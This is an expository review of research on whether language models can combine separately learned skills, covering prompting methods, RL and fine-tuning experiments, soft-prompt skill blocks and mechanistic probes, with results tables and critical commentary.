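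Chen, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Skills-in-Context*, got some of the best results with a prompt in three parts. It starts with a short list of skills and instructions for using them. Solved examples follow, usually two, and each step in them names the skill it uses. The new problem comes last. This is a shortened version of their prompt for joining the last letters of words:

```
Skill "words to list": put the given words in a list.
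Skill "last letter": find a word's final letter. 'apple' gives 'e'.

Suppose the task is to join the last letters of 'apple, banana'. The "words to list" step gives the list ['apple', 'banana']. The "last letter" step then gives 'e' for 'apple' and 'a' for 'banana', so the answer is 'e a'.

Problem: join the last letters of 'than, sees, daisy, stable'.
```

The researchers showed the models how to solve small problems and tested them on larger ones. They compared their prompt with ordinary question-and-answer examples, chain-of-thought examples, and methods that make the model split a problem into sub-problems before solving it.

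| Task and model (% correct) | Demonstrated | Tested | Ordinary examples | Chain of thought | Splitting first | Skills-in-Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters, text-davinci-003 | 1–2 words | 12 words | 10 | 31 | 80 | 98 |
| Last letters, ChatGPT | 1–2 words | 100 words | 28 | 56 | 76 | 100 |
| Addition, text-davinci-003 | 2–3 digits | 7 digits | 58.5 | 38 | not tested | 98.5 |
| Multiplication, ChatGPT | 2–3 digits | 5 digits | 0 | 2 | not tested | 48.5 |
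| Largest sum without neighbors, ChatGPT | 4–5 numbers | 8 numbers | 0 | 55.5 | not tested | 92 |
| Multi-step questions, ChatGPT | some combinations | new combinations | 40.3 | 46.4 | 73.5 | 80.8 |

The gains are large, but the harder problems in the first five rows mostly require using the demonstrated skills more times. For example, a model shown how to join the last letters of two words must repeat the procedure for 100 words. Only the multi-step questions require new combinations, and on those the prompt scored 7 points higher than the splitting method.

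Chen and colleagues also removed parts of the prompt to see which ones mattered. On the largest-sum task, the model scored 98% with the full prompt, 94% without the list of skills, and 82% without the skill names in the solved steps, compared with 72% for an ordinary chain of thought. On this task, linking each step to a skill mattered more than describing the skills beforehand. Chen and colleagues attribute these scores to ChatGPT, but the 98% and 72% match their GPT-4 results elsewhere.

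The prompt doesn't have to list every skill the model needs. With a prompt that listed skills and gave solved examples, GPT-4 scored 56.4% on the MATH competition problems, compared with 50.3% with long chain-of-thought examples. About a quarter of the skills it named in its solutions were not in the prompt. For one triangle problem, it named Heron's formula, which gives a triangle's area from its side lengths, although the formula was in neither the list nor the examples. The solved examples apparently taught GPT-4 a solution format that it could use with skills it already had.

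### Taking away the worked combination

In *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, Xu, Shi and Liang (2024) tested whether models can combine operations without seeing an example of the combination. They invented symbols for simple operations, such as an asterisk before a word for "capitalize it" and parentheses around two words for "swap them". After examples of each operation alone, the model is given `( * bell * ford )` and should output FORD BELL. They also tried prompts with examples of the combination itself.

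| Task (% correct, Llama 2 70B) | Each skill alone | Combined, single-skill examples | Combined, combined examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalize a word, add 1 to a number | 99 and 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Capitalize two words and swap them | 100 and 100 | 37 | 100 |
| Add two spelled-out numbers and capitalize the sum | 99 and 99 | 44 | 100 |
| Replace two words by their opposites and swap them | 65 and 100 | 0 | 37 |

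In the first task, each operation applies to its own part of the input, so "684 cat" becomes "685 CAT". The model did much worse on the other tasks, which apply both operations to the same words. On the second task, it apparently didn't infer from the separate examples what the two symbols mean when they occur together. It could carry out both operations, since combined examples raised its score to 100%. The order of operations can't explain the failures either, because capitalizing and swapping give the same answer in either order. Larger models did not reliably do better. The original Llama scored 30% on this task with 13 billion parameters and 13% with 65 billion.

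Xu and colleagues explain the contrast with a theorem about a very simple one-layer network. If two tasks depend on separate features of the input, examples of both tasks together help at least as much as the sum of the benefits from each set alone. But in the theorem, a combined answer is a list of separate labels, so the result fits "685 CAT" much better than tasks where one operation works on the result of another. For tasks that share features, they prove only that the network fails to benefit in at least one case.

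*Compositional-ARC* reports an even larger gap on visual puzzles. An object's shape, its color and the presence of a neighboring object each determine a transformation, such as a rotation or a one-cell move, and the model has to apply all three. OpenAI's o3-mini solved 64% of the puzzles when the prompt showed three examples of the full combination, but only 0.5% when the prompt showed the transformations singly and in pairs. In over 30% of its errors, it applied only one of the three transformations.

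The examples did contain enough information to solve most of the puzzles. A network with only 5.7 million parameters, trained on many such puzzles with changing rules, solved 78% of them from the same examples. Across four versions of the test, it averaged 87%. That average fell to 75% without the examples of single transformations and to 21% without the examples of pairs, so the pairs helped it more.

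### When more examples of a skill lower accuracy

A natural remedy is to show both the separate skills and their combination. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, tried this with 12 open models and nine composite tasks from the suite that Xu and colleagues had built. One prompt teaches opposites and swapping as follows:

| Example | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
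| Opposites | `* Dry Lie` | Wet Stand |
| Swap | `Sad Less #` | Less Sad |
| Both | `* Eager Proud #` | Humble Listless |
| Question | `* Rich Humble #` | ? |

The opposites of "Rich" and "Humble" are "Poor" and "Proud", and swapping those two gives "Proud Poor". A model that only takes opposites would answer "Poor Proud", and one that only swaps the words would answer "Humble Rich".

More examples of the combination raised accuracy, as expected, but more examples of the single skills usually lowered it. Going from 2 to 30 examples per skill lowered Llama-13B's accuracy by 7.5 percentage points on average. Larger models lost little accuracy on tasks that were already easy for them, but still lost some on harder ones such as opposites plus swap.

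Liu and colleagues conclude from the wrong answers that models often match a question to one kind of example in the prompt and do only what that example does. As they added examples of opposites, more outputs matched the opposites-only answer, and fewer matched the swapped or the correct one. Adding composite examples had the reverse effect, and it also lowered accuracy on questions that needed only one skill.

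Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, had found similar behavior with unrelated tasks. When a prompt mixes examples of several tasks, models divide their probability among the answers that each task would give. Roughly,

P(answer | prompt) ≈ Σ over tasks of P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

When a prompt contained equal numbers of examples from two tasks, a small Transformer trained on one task at a time gave each task's answer about half the probability. Large models such as Llama 3 70B also spread their probability across tasks, but they favored some tasks over others.

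The models in Liu and colleagues' experiment must use the question itself, as well as the number of examples, to decide which examples are relevant. With 5 composite examples in the prompt, raising the number of examples per skill from 2 to 30 cuts the composite examples' share of the prompt from 5/9 (56%) to 5/65 (8%). If the models chose purely by the number of examples, accuracy would have fallen far more than it did.

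Models seem to choose which examples to follow mostly by the symbols in the question. When Liu and colleagues replaced `*` and `#` in the composite examples and the question with unrelated parentheses, extra single-skill examples had little effect. When they kept the symbols but changed what the composite examples did to the words, extra single-skill examples still affected accuracy. A question in ordinary language gives more clues about what it requires than `*` and `#` do, so extra single-skill examples may do less harm outside such tests.

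Liu and colleagues also compared the outputs of Mistral 7B's attention layers, which bring in information from earlier words, on single-skill and composite questions. For opposites plus swap, the outputs were about as similar between the two groups as within either one. For opposites plus past tense, which the model handles well, the two groups were easier to tell apart. This fits the idea that the model often fails to distinguish composite questions from single-skill ones, though the comparison covers only two tasks.

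### Matching each example to its step

Telling the model which examples are composite helps only a little. Liu and colleagues tested nine models with tags such as "simple1" and "composite". The tags raised each model's average accuracy by between 0.1 and 11.4 points, but extra single-skill examples still lowered accuracy.

Chain-of-thought examples don't solve the problem either. Given such examples, one model got the first step of `* Grow Respect #` right, replacing the words with their opposites to get "Shrink Disrespect #". The second step was only to swap the words, but the model also took their opposites again and answered "Respect Grow".

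Liu and colleagues use learning theory to show what correct matching could achieve. Suppose a task applies T operations in a row, each from a set of |H| possibilities. From k examples that show only final answers, a learner can, with probability 1 − δ, get its error down to

(T ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / k

A learner that knows which examples belong to which step can work out each operation separately. If any two operations disagree on more than a share ε of inputs, it can identify the whole sequence with

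(ln|H| + ln(T/δ)) / ε

examples of each step. With 100 possible operations, ten steps, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, that is 20 examples per step. With final answers alone, it would take 99 examples just to guarantee an error below one half.

If the 20 examples are worked problems that show every intermediate result, the same 20 serve all ten steps. If each example shows only one skill, the learner needs 20 for each step, or 200 in total, which saves effort only if it can reuse them for other tasks. If the learner can't tell the kinds of example apart, its error stays high on some tasks no matter how many examples it gets. These results concern idealized learners, so they show that matching examples to steps can help, but not that language models learn this way.

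The theory suggested a new prompt format, which Liu and colleagues call expanded chain of thought. It treats a single-skill example as a composite example with missing steps:

| Example | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | `* Dry Lie` | Wet Stand | ??? |
| Swap | ??? | `Sad Less #` | Less Sad |
| Both | `* Rich Humble #` | `Poor Proud #` | Proud Poor |

With 30 examples of each skill and two of the combination, the 12 models averaged 63.6% without written steps, 66.7% with an ordinary chain of thought and 73.4% with an expanded chain of thought. Ten of the models did best with the expanded chain of thought. Llama 2 7B did better without written steps, and Llama 3.3 70B did slightly better with an ordinary chain of thought (92.2% against 91.3%). With the expanded chain of thought, most models improved when given more single-skill examples.

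This is good evidence that poor alignment caused much of the harm. The method has limited practical use because whoever writes the prompt must already know which skill belongs to which step, and working that out is a large part of solving many problems. Liu and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. The 92.2% for Llama 3.3 suggests that stronger models need less of this help, at least on tasks this simple.

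### Can models learn a new task by composing old ones?

Models often fail to combine skills from separate examples, but they may still combine skills learned in training to make sense of a prompt. Li, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, tested this idea against two other accounts of in-context learning. The idea, which builds on Hahn and Goyal's theory, is that the model uses the examples to find a suitable combination of tasks it already knows. The first alternative is that the examples only help the model recognize a single task it already knows. The second is that training has given the model a general learning algorithm, which it applies to whatever examples it sees.

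Li and colleagues tested whether models rely on recognizing familiar tasks by replacing the answers in text classification tasks with arbitrary words. A positive film review might now have the label "tang". Llama 2 70B's training data is unlikely to have included such a task, but with 32 examples the model scored above 80% on average, compared with about 41% for guessing, which recognizing a familiar task can't explain.

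Next they kept the answers the same and replaced the words of the reviews. They argue that a general learning algorithm should cope with this too. The model did no better than chance, while a simple statistical classifier given the same examples scored about 50%, roughly 9 points above chance. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model had to learn a new meaning for every word of a review, whereas the earlier test changed only a few labels. The classifier's small lead over chance also shows how little anyone could learn from so few examples.

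If the model combines tasks, it could classify the review as usual and then translate the label into the new word. Its score on the whole task should then depend on how well it learns the translation as a separate task. Across 500 random translations, the correlation between the two scores was 0.34 to 0.42, depending on the dataset. This supports the idea that the model combines tasks, but translation scores account for only 12–18% of the variation in whole-task scores.

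The model also learned familiar relations more easily than random ones. On a dataset with many categories, it scored 96% when each new label was a synonym of the old one and 60% when the labels were random. Li and colleagues suggest that even seemingly random labels could be combinations of familiar relations, since a chain of synonyms can lead from "positive" to "tang". But if chains that long count, almost any relabeling is a composition, which makes the hypothesis very hard to refute. The researchers tested only Llama 2 models and acknowledge that their formal account is incomplete.

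### What the prompts supply

Li and colleagues' results are compatible with the failures that Liu and colleagues found. Every example in Li's experiments shows the result of the whole combination, from the original review to the new label, so the model never has to assemble the task from separate demonstrations. The other prompts also differ in what the model has to work out for itself.

| Prompt | Skills | Names | Order | Connection |
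|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, single-skill examples | Shown separately | Symbols | Not shown | Not shown |
| Liu and colleagues, mixed examples | Shown separately | Symbols | Implied by composite examples | Final results only |
| Liu and colleagues, expanded chain of thought | Shown separately | Symbols and step numbers | Stated | Intermediate results |
| Chen and colleagues | Described separately | Words | Shown in solved examples | Intermediate results |
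| Li and colleagues | Not shown separately | None | Not shown | Final results only |

Models combine skills better when the prompt shows how one skill's result is used in the next, since demonstrating and naming the skills is often not enough. This explains most of the apparent conflict between Chen and colleagues' success and Liu and colleagues' failures. Chen and colleagues also used mostly familiar operations and, in many tests, stronger models, which may explain some of the difference. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) finds a similar problem in small models on artificial tasks. The models can perform individual operations reliably but still struggle to choose between them and move from one to the next.

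In semantic parsing, Codex solved about a third of mixed calendar requests without any mixed examples. This is only an apparent exception, because demonstrations that cover local structures show how neighboring operations connect, and the programming language determines how larger pieces fit together. By contrast, an example such as `* Dry Lie` doesn't show how the asterisk behaves next to #.

Developers of AI agents face a related problem with "skills", which in their field are packages of instructions. *SkillFusion* (2026) points out that putting several packages into a prompt leaves the agent to reconcile them, and proposes a tool that resolves conflicts and repetition among them beforehand. *Generative Skill Composition for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a model trained to predict which packages a task needs and in what order.

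When a method gathers one example per skill, as AdaptMI does for mathematics, the model must still work out how to order and connect the skills. It may instead imitate the example that most resembles the question and neglect the other skills. This risk is lower for ordinary mathematics problems, because the question describes what to find and most solved examples already combine several skills. The method would probably still benefit from notes saying which step each example illustrates, or from one worked problem that combines the skills. Researchers could test the notes by adding them without changing the examples. If correct notes raised accuracy more than equally long notes that assigned the examples to the wrong steps, missing information about how the skills connect would be a likely cause of the earlier errors.

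## Does training on single skills produce the ability to combine them?

Models mostly can't combine skills they have only practiced one at a time. Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment suggested this for short pieces of writing. Experiments on algorithmic tasks test it more strictly, because the researchers control which skills a model has practiced and can check every answer. Practice on small combinations often helps much more, although training on single skills would save a lot of work if it were enough, since single-skill problems are easy to write and check and there are far fewer of them than combinations.

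### When knowing the parts doesn't help

A model that reuses skills should learn a composite task quickly once it knows the sub-tasks. Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues tested this in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024) by training a 150-million-parameter network from scratch on four composite tasks and their sub-tasks.

In one task, the input starts with a cue such as "ab". The model has to find the word that begins with those letters, say "ab4fq", and output the word to its right. It then looks for a word that begins with the last two letters of the word it found, "fq", and repeats the process. Three sub-tasks taught the model to copy words, to copy them in reverse order and to follow a chain of matches. A fourth had it write both the matching words and their right-hand neighbors. The full task asks only for the neighbors, so a model that had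 learned the fourth sub-task only had to stop writing the matching words.

The model learned every sub-task, but it needed about a million examples to learn the full task, roughly ten times as many as all the sub-tasks together required. Training on the sub-tasks alongside the full task was not significantly better than training on the full task alone. The other three composite tasks, which included multiplying large numbers, also took more examples than their sub-tasks combined. Thomm and colleagues suspect that the network learned each composite task from scratch instead of reusing what it had learned.

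The intermediate words seem to have been the difficulty. A smaller network learned the task from 300,000 examples when the researchers trained its middle layers to predict parts of the computation, while the larger network, given as many examples but not this extra training, failed to solve any problems.

This is strong evidence about networks trained from scratch, but a pretrained language model has already read many texts that combine skills. GPT-4 solved none of the problems in the cue task, even when the prompt included examples that showed every step. The early reasoning model o1-preview solved 70% when the prompt described the procedure.

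### Training on operations and training on whole tasks

He and colleagues started from pretrained models and used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that earned a reward. One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on single operations on data structures, such as inserting 4 at position 2 (counting from 0) of the list [1, 2, 3] to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. Another copy trained on whole tasks, such as making that insertion, then deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1 to get [2, 5, 4, 3]. Both copies trained for the same number of steps, and only a correct final answer earned a reward. Training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and test problems had lengths of up to 30.

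The whole tasks came in three kinds. The simplest repeated one operation, and the next mixed insertions with deletions. The hardest split into branches that were later merged, as in building a segment tree, a structure that stores results for parts of a list. To build one that stores sums for [3, 1, 4, 2], the model adds the numbers in each half to get 4 and 6, then adds these to get 10.

| Whole task | After practice on single operations | After practice on whole tasks |
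|---|---|---|
| One operation repeated | Slight improvement | Clear improvement |
| Insertions and deletions mixed | Little or no improvement | Clear improvement |
| Branches that merge | Little improvement, soon near zero as length grows | Much better, but falls sharply as length grows |

Transfer did work in the other direction. The copy trained on whole tasks did about as well on single operations as the copy trained only on single operations. He et al. found the same asymmetry in OLMo 3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B when they mixed insertions and deletions.

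Whole tasks provide much more practice at single operations in the same number of training steps, since a problem with ten insertions exercises insertion ten times. But this could hardly explain the gap on the branching task, where every copy, including the untrained one, already did single operations almost perfectly.

Practice on whole tasks also has limits, since it brought only modest gains on problems that needed an unfamiliar skill, such as working in several dimensions or turning a story about clinic appointments into a data structure. Models that He and colleagues fine-tuned on correct step-by-step solutions did well on problems of the lengths they were trained on but much worse on longer ones. Models trained by reinforcement learning declined less on the longer problems.

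A small pilot repeated the comparison with requests that a model answers by calling software functions. Training on requests that need one call transferred poorly to requests that need several. However, the calls run in parallel and none depends on another's result, so the pilot mainly tests whether a model detects that a request has several parts.

### Why transfer works mostly in one direction

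He and colleagues explain the asymmetry with a bound on how often a model can fail. Suppose it makes errors on a share ε of single-operation problems. Its failure rate on whole tasks with T steps is then at most

P(failure) ≤ C × ε, where C = max over situations c of [μ₁(c) + … + μ_T(c)] / q(c)

A situation consists of the operations that could correctly come next and their inputs. In this formula, q(c) is how often situation c occurs in single-operation practice, and μ_t(c) is how often it occurs at step t of a whole task if the model has made no mistake so far.

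C is at least T. The two are equal when each situation is as common in practice as in whole tasks, and the only remaining problem is then that errors accumulate across steps. With ten steps and a 1% error rate, at most 10% of whole tasks fail, close to the 9.6% given by the product rule.

C grows when situations that were rare in the practice problems come up often in whole tasks. Suppose one kind of situation makes up 2% of the practice problems but 20% of the steps in whole tasks, and the model fails half the time in that situation and never otherwise. Its error rate is 1% on the practice problems but 10% per step in whole tasks, so if the steps are independent, it gets 65% of ten-step tasks wrong. C is 100 in this example, and the bound guarantees nothing.

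Accuracy on single skills tells us even less about performance on branching tasks. A model building a segment tree may be able to work on either half next, and single-operation problems never present such a choice. A model could therefore solve all of those problems and still make any number of errors when it has to choose.

Bounding performance on single skills from performance on whole tasks is much simpler. If a wrong first step always makes the final answer wrong, a model that solves 90% of whole tasks gets the first step wrong at most 10% of the time. Under that assumption, good performance on whole tasks guarantees good performance on single operations like the ones that come first in those tasks.

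These are worst-case limits, so they show that transfer can fail but not why it did. Accumulating errors can't fully explain the failure, because if they did, any improvement on single operations should also help on whole tasks. For example, raising accuracy per step from 90% to 95% would raise success on ten steps from 35% to 60%. Practice on single operations usually improved accuracy on them but barely helped with the mixed chains. Either the chains led to unfamiliar situations, as He and colleagues argue, or they needed something that single operations never exercise, such as keeping track of a list as it changes.

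### Rewarding the simplest combinations

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that practice on problems combining just two functions had a large effect. They taught Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a set of 25 functions that change a string of letters, each with a meaningless name such as `func_16`. One function removes repeated neighboring letters, so "tiheass" becomes "tiheas". Another appends a reversed copy of the string. Applying them in that order turns "tiheass" into "tiheassaehit", while the opposite order gives "tiheasaehit".

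In the first stage, the model was given the function definitions and solved problems that each used a single function. The researchers then removed the definitions and fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions, so it had to remember what each function name meant. The second stage used only some of the functions, and the tests used combinations of the others.

| Second stage | Two functions (% correct) | Three functions (% correct) |
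|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | below 25 | near 0 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct two-function solutions | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64 | 27 |

The first row shows that training on single skills did little to help the model combine them. That model solved about 90% of single-function problems, so the product rule predicts 81% on pairs. Rewarding two-function problems improved accuracy even on longer ones, with about 15% correct on four functions. Accuracy still fell faster than the product rule predicts. A score of 64% on two functions corresponds to 80% per function, so the rule predicts 51% on three and 41% on four.

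The kinds of mistakes also changed. Yuan and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the answers to three-function problems. After the other kinds of training, more than half of the answers ignored the combination, for instance by applying only one function. After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, no answers did this, and most of the mistakes came from getting a single function wrong.

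Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model anything new or only makes it produce more often the solutions it could already find. If it only does the second, the original model should catch up when given many attempts. On five-function problems, the trained model's lead instead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, report a similar result for a Transformer they pretrained on chains of symbol replacements, so they knew everything it had seen. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Fine-tuning on correct solutions helped at first, but the gains then levelled off.

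The model Yuan and colleagues started from may exaggerate the gain from reinforcement learning. Its first stage of training used about 116,000 single-function solutions, which could have taught it to handle every problem as if it had only one function. Ignoring nested functions this often is odd for a model trained on so much code, so reinforcement learning may have partly restored an ability that the first stage suppressed. But fine-tuning on two-function solutions should have corrected such a habit too, and the model trained that way reached only 15%.

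The new ability carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, if the numbers are 95, 14 and 18 and the target is 99, a solution is 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and adding two-function string problems raised it to 35%. A model with the same string training but no Countdown basics failed completely. The model may have learned from the string problems to combine operations in general, or to work through any problem more thoroughly.

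*OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on separate mathematics skills often raised accuracy on those skills above 69%, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that needed two of them together. This fits the first row of Yuan and colleagues' results, since the training never rewarded combining skills.

*Select and Improve* (2026) is harder to reconcile with their results. It used reinforcement learning to train a model on chains of three to five algebra problems. Accuracy improved substantially if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains. Without them, it did not improve at all, even though the model had the individual skills.

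The length of the chains may explain the difference, because reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce until the model gets something right. Yuan and colleagues' model made 16 attempts at each problem, and training skipped any problem where all of them failed. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one of the 16 succeeds on 56% of problems, but if the chance is 0.1%, at least one succeeds on fewer than 2%. Two-function problems may have been just easy enough for the model to solve some and begin learning, while chains of three to five parts were too hard.

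### Longer puzzles and new shapes

A model might solve longer chains just by repeating a familiar procedure more often, so Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated length from new ways of combining operations. They trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on Countdown puzzles with three or four numbers. Each solution has a pattern, such as A/B + C for 9 / 3 + 1. The usual method of generating puzzles at random favors easy patterns, because there are 120 ways to produce A + B + C + D but only one to produce A/(B − C/D). Park and colleagues made all patterns about equally common.

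The models improved on longer puzzles. With 32 attempts per puzzle, they solved 68–75% of five-number puzzles and 41–45% of six-number ones, depending on the model's size. This measure is generous because a puzzle counts as solved if any one of the 32 attempts succeeds.

To test new combinations at a fixed length, the researchers removed A/B + C from training, along with every four-number pattern built on it. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to use these patterns anyway, first in three-number puzzles and then in four-number ones. Before reinforcement learning, it could already write such expressions but very rarely did so when a puzzle needed them. Practice on other patterns apparently taught it when to use this one, which is a more interesting kind of transfer than carrying out one more step.

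Some patterns remained harder than others. In 8 / (3 − 8/3) = 24, the complicated part comes last, so the model has to commit to dividing 8 before it writes out the divisor. Park and colleagues call this difficulty a "lookahead bottleneck". In (5 × 7 + 1) / 2 = 18, the complicated part comes first. The table shows how often four-number solutions using each kind of pattern were correct.

| Last operation and shape (% correct) | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
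|---|---|---|---|
| Division, three numbers before the sign | 77 | 77 | 83 |
| Division, two numbers on each side | 88 | 85 | 91 |
| Division, three numbers after the sign | 61 | 76 | 80 |
| Subtraction, three numbers before the sign | 81 | 78 | 84 |
| Subtraction, two numbers on each side | 92 | 89 | 90 |
| Subtraction, three numbers after the sign | 73 | 76 | 86 |

Balanced patterns were the easiest for every model. The bottleneck is large only in the smallest model, where putting the complicated part last lowers scores by 16 points for division and 8 for subtraction. In the two larger models the drop is at most 3 points, and the largest model scores higher on subtraction when the complicated part comes last. Park and colleagues call the bottleneck fundamental, but modest growth in model size seems to remove most of it, at least in puzzles this short.

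The researchers also compared a model's formal mathematical proofs with the examples it had trained on before reinforcement learning. Proofs with the larger part last made up 35% of the examples but 29% of the model's output on the same problems. The decrease is in the expected direction, but the researchers had no copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, so the earlier training could also have caused it.

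### Skills learned separately on a frozen model

Developers would like to add skills to a model one at a time without retraining it. One method is a soft prompt, a short block of learned numbers that is added to the model's input like a few extra words, while the model's own parameters stay frozen. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) tests whether such blocks work together. The researchers trained a separate block for each of six operations on strings of digits. One operation moves the first digit to the end, turning 26647378 into 66473782. Another swaps the two digits in each neighboring pair, turning that result into 66747328. They trained six more blocks to edit the name or total in short records.

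The experiment compared two ways of applying two skills. With one call, the model received both blocks and had to write the final answer immediately. With two calls, it applied the first skill and wrote the result, which became the input for the second skill.

| Model (average % correct) | Digits, one call | Digits, two calls | Records, one call | Records, two calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 6.4 | 100.0 | 7.6 | 100.0 |
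| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.3 | 99.9 | 1.1 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.9 | 88.2 | 2.0 | 99.0 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 2.7 | 100.0 | not tested | not tested |

Weak individual skills don't explain the failures in a single call. The 88.2% figure includes a training run in which one skill failed on its own. Without that run, it is 98.1%.

The models can also perform two operations in one call. They already knew several other digit operations, such as reversing the string, and each new block was trained alongside six of these. When the researchers combined a new skill with one of those familiar operations, median accuracy in one call was 100% in either order on all four models. Every model had exceptions, with the most on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, where about a quarter of the combinations fell below 90% when the familiar operation came first. However, this control changes two things at once, because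 the model learned the familiar operation in its own parameters and the new block was also trained alongside it.

A further test on the two smaller Qwen models helps separate these explanations. The researchers retrained each block alongside other learned blocks that they kept fixed. Median accuracy with those partners rose to 98.0% and 95.3%, so learned blocks can work together. They then replaced each partner with a block trained separately for the same operation. Every replacement was at least 90% accurate on its own, but median accuracy on the combinations dropped to 12.7% and 0.5%. The retrained blocks had mostly learned to work with their particular partners rather than with other blocks that perform the same operations.

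This evidence is too narrow to support a general conclusion about language models. The largest model tested has 7 billion parameters, the tasks are artificial, and the models couldn't write out any steps within a call. Also, a soft prompt can only steer a frozen model, while ordinary training changes the model's parameters. The method failed to teach most of the individual skills to Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, which suggests that it is fragile even for single skills.

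### A more favorable result with the same method

*Skill Neologisms* had introduced this way of learning digit skills and reached a more optimistic conclusion. The researchers treat each block as a new word in the model's vocabulary and put it where the name of the skill would go. They trained one new word for moving the last digit to the front and another for replacing even digits with 1 and odd digits with 0. The model could then often apply both skills to the same digits, although the two words had never been trained together. It did much better with the new words than with 10 to 100 ordinary examples of each skill in its prompt.

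The two findings conflict less than they seem to. The order of these two operations doesn't affect the answer, so 472 becomes 110 either way. *Skill Neologisms* pools the two orders, and accuracy falls from about 57% on two digits to about 21% on eight. *When Skills Fail to Compose* repeated the experiment and found similar pooled scores, from 27% to 49% across all lengths. When it scored the orders separately, accuracy was about 13% with the shift first and between 44% and 90% with the shift second, depending on the training run.

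The choice of skills also made the method look more effective. In the later study's tests, replacing the digits and then shifting them was the most successful of 27 ordered pairs on every Qwen model. On the smallest model, it scored 69%, while the average pair scored about 7%.

*Skill Neologisms* also tests combination in ordinary language. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct separately learned a new word for each of two Skill-Mix skills, modus ponens and statistical syllogism, from 300 examples each. Given both words, the model usually wrote texts that illustrated both skills, while training on one skill by other methods didn't produce the other. But combining these skills is much easier than applying one digit operation to the result of another, because neither skill has to use the other's result.

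### What makes composition more likely

*Skill Neologisms* has some of the clearest evidence for practice on combinations, because it varies that practice while keeping the number of examples at 100,000. The researchers trained a new word on problems with one operation, up to two, or up to three. They then tested the word together with a familiar operation that they had left out of its training.

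| Most operations per training problem | Digit replacement + new partner (% correct) | Digit shift + new partner (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 46 |
| 2 | 60 | 72 |
| 3 | 85 | 72 |

Results vary widely between partners within most of these averages, but including any combinations at all produces a large average gain for both skills. Combining a skill with several partners may teach the model what the skill does regardless of which skills accompany it.

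Practice at combining skills doesn't always carry over to new combinations. In *When Skills Fail to Compose*, the researchers repaired failing pairs on the smallest Qwen model by retraining the second skill on 256 examples of each combination. Accuracy on those combinations then averaged 90.4%, but when the first skill was one left out of the retraining, accuracy only rose from 5.7% to 10.4%. Retraining could also damage the second skill, whose median accuracy on its own fell to between 1% and 23% after eight examples of a combination and no practice on the original task. Yuan and colleagues' model did carry its practice over to new functions, perhaps because training could change all its parameters rather than just one small block.

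Written intermediate results also help, but comparing one call with two overstates how much, because two calls also give the model more computation and put each block directly before its input, as in training. In one call, the second block separates the first from the digits. This separation alone may cause failures, since leaving 20 empty positions after the block nearly eliminated 63 of 66 digit skills. But most pairs on the smallest Qwen model still failed when the researchers trained blocks to tolerate inserted material, so separation doesn't fully explain the failures.

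Combining skills also depends on whether the model already knows how they connect. The researchers replaced the record-editing blocks with written instructions and worked examples, which draw on what a model has learned from ordinary text. The 7-billion-parameter model could then usually make two edits in one call if they changed different parts of the record, such as abbreviating the first name and doubling the total. On 16 of 18 such pairs, it did about as well with one call as with two. But when both edits changed the total and their order mattered, as in adding 5 and then doubling, the model still did worse with one call than with two on all six pairs.

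## Do the named skills correspond to anything inside the model?

A model could combine skills without having a separate part for each one. A named skill such as "finding the whole from a part" may correspond to something in the network, or it may only be a useful way for people to sort problems. To show that a skill is part of a model, researchers need to find something inside the network that does the same job on many problems, and show that changing it changes the answers. They have looked for such parts in small networks trained on known skills and in ordinary language models.

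### Selecting a function and carrying it out

In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, researchers trained small transformers to edit strings of six symbols, drawn from a set of ten. Each prompt names a chain of five functions, each of which replaces every symbol according to a fixed table. Every position in the chain has four functions of its own, plus the option of changing nothing, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains.

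A model trained on only one function at a time got 14% of the symbols right on these chains, barely better than the 10% expected from guessing. A model trained on 100 random chains was essentially perfect on all 3,125 chains if it wrote out the string after each function. When models had to give the final string immediately, even training on 2,000 chains raised accuracy to only 66%.

When models answered without written steps, they did better if one function replaced symbols and the other rearranged them. They reached 99% accuracy after training on 250 of the 625 possible pairs of functions. Replacing and rearranging symbols give the same result in either order, so neither function needs the other's output.

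The researchers compared the transformer's attention layers with its feed-forward layers, which process one position at a time. After every layer, they applied the model's output layer to its internal state and measured how well this already predicted the answer. Accuracy jumped after feed-forward layers and rarely rose after attention layers. In a model with one layer of each kind, attention went mainly to the name of the next function and the symbol that function had to replace. Attention therefore seems to select the function, and the feed-forward layer seems to apply it.

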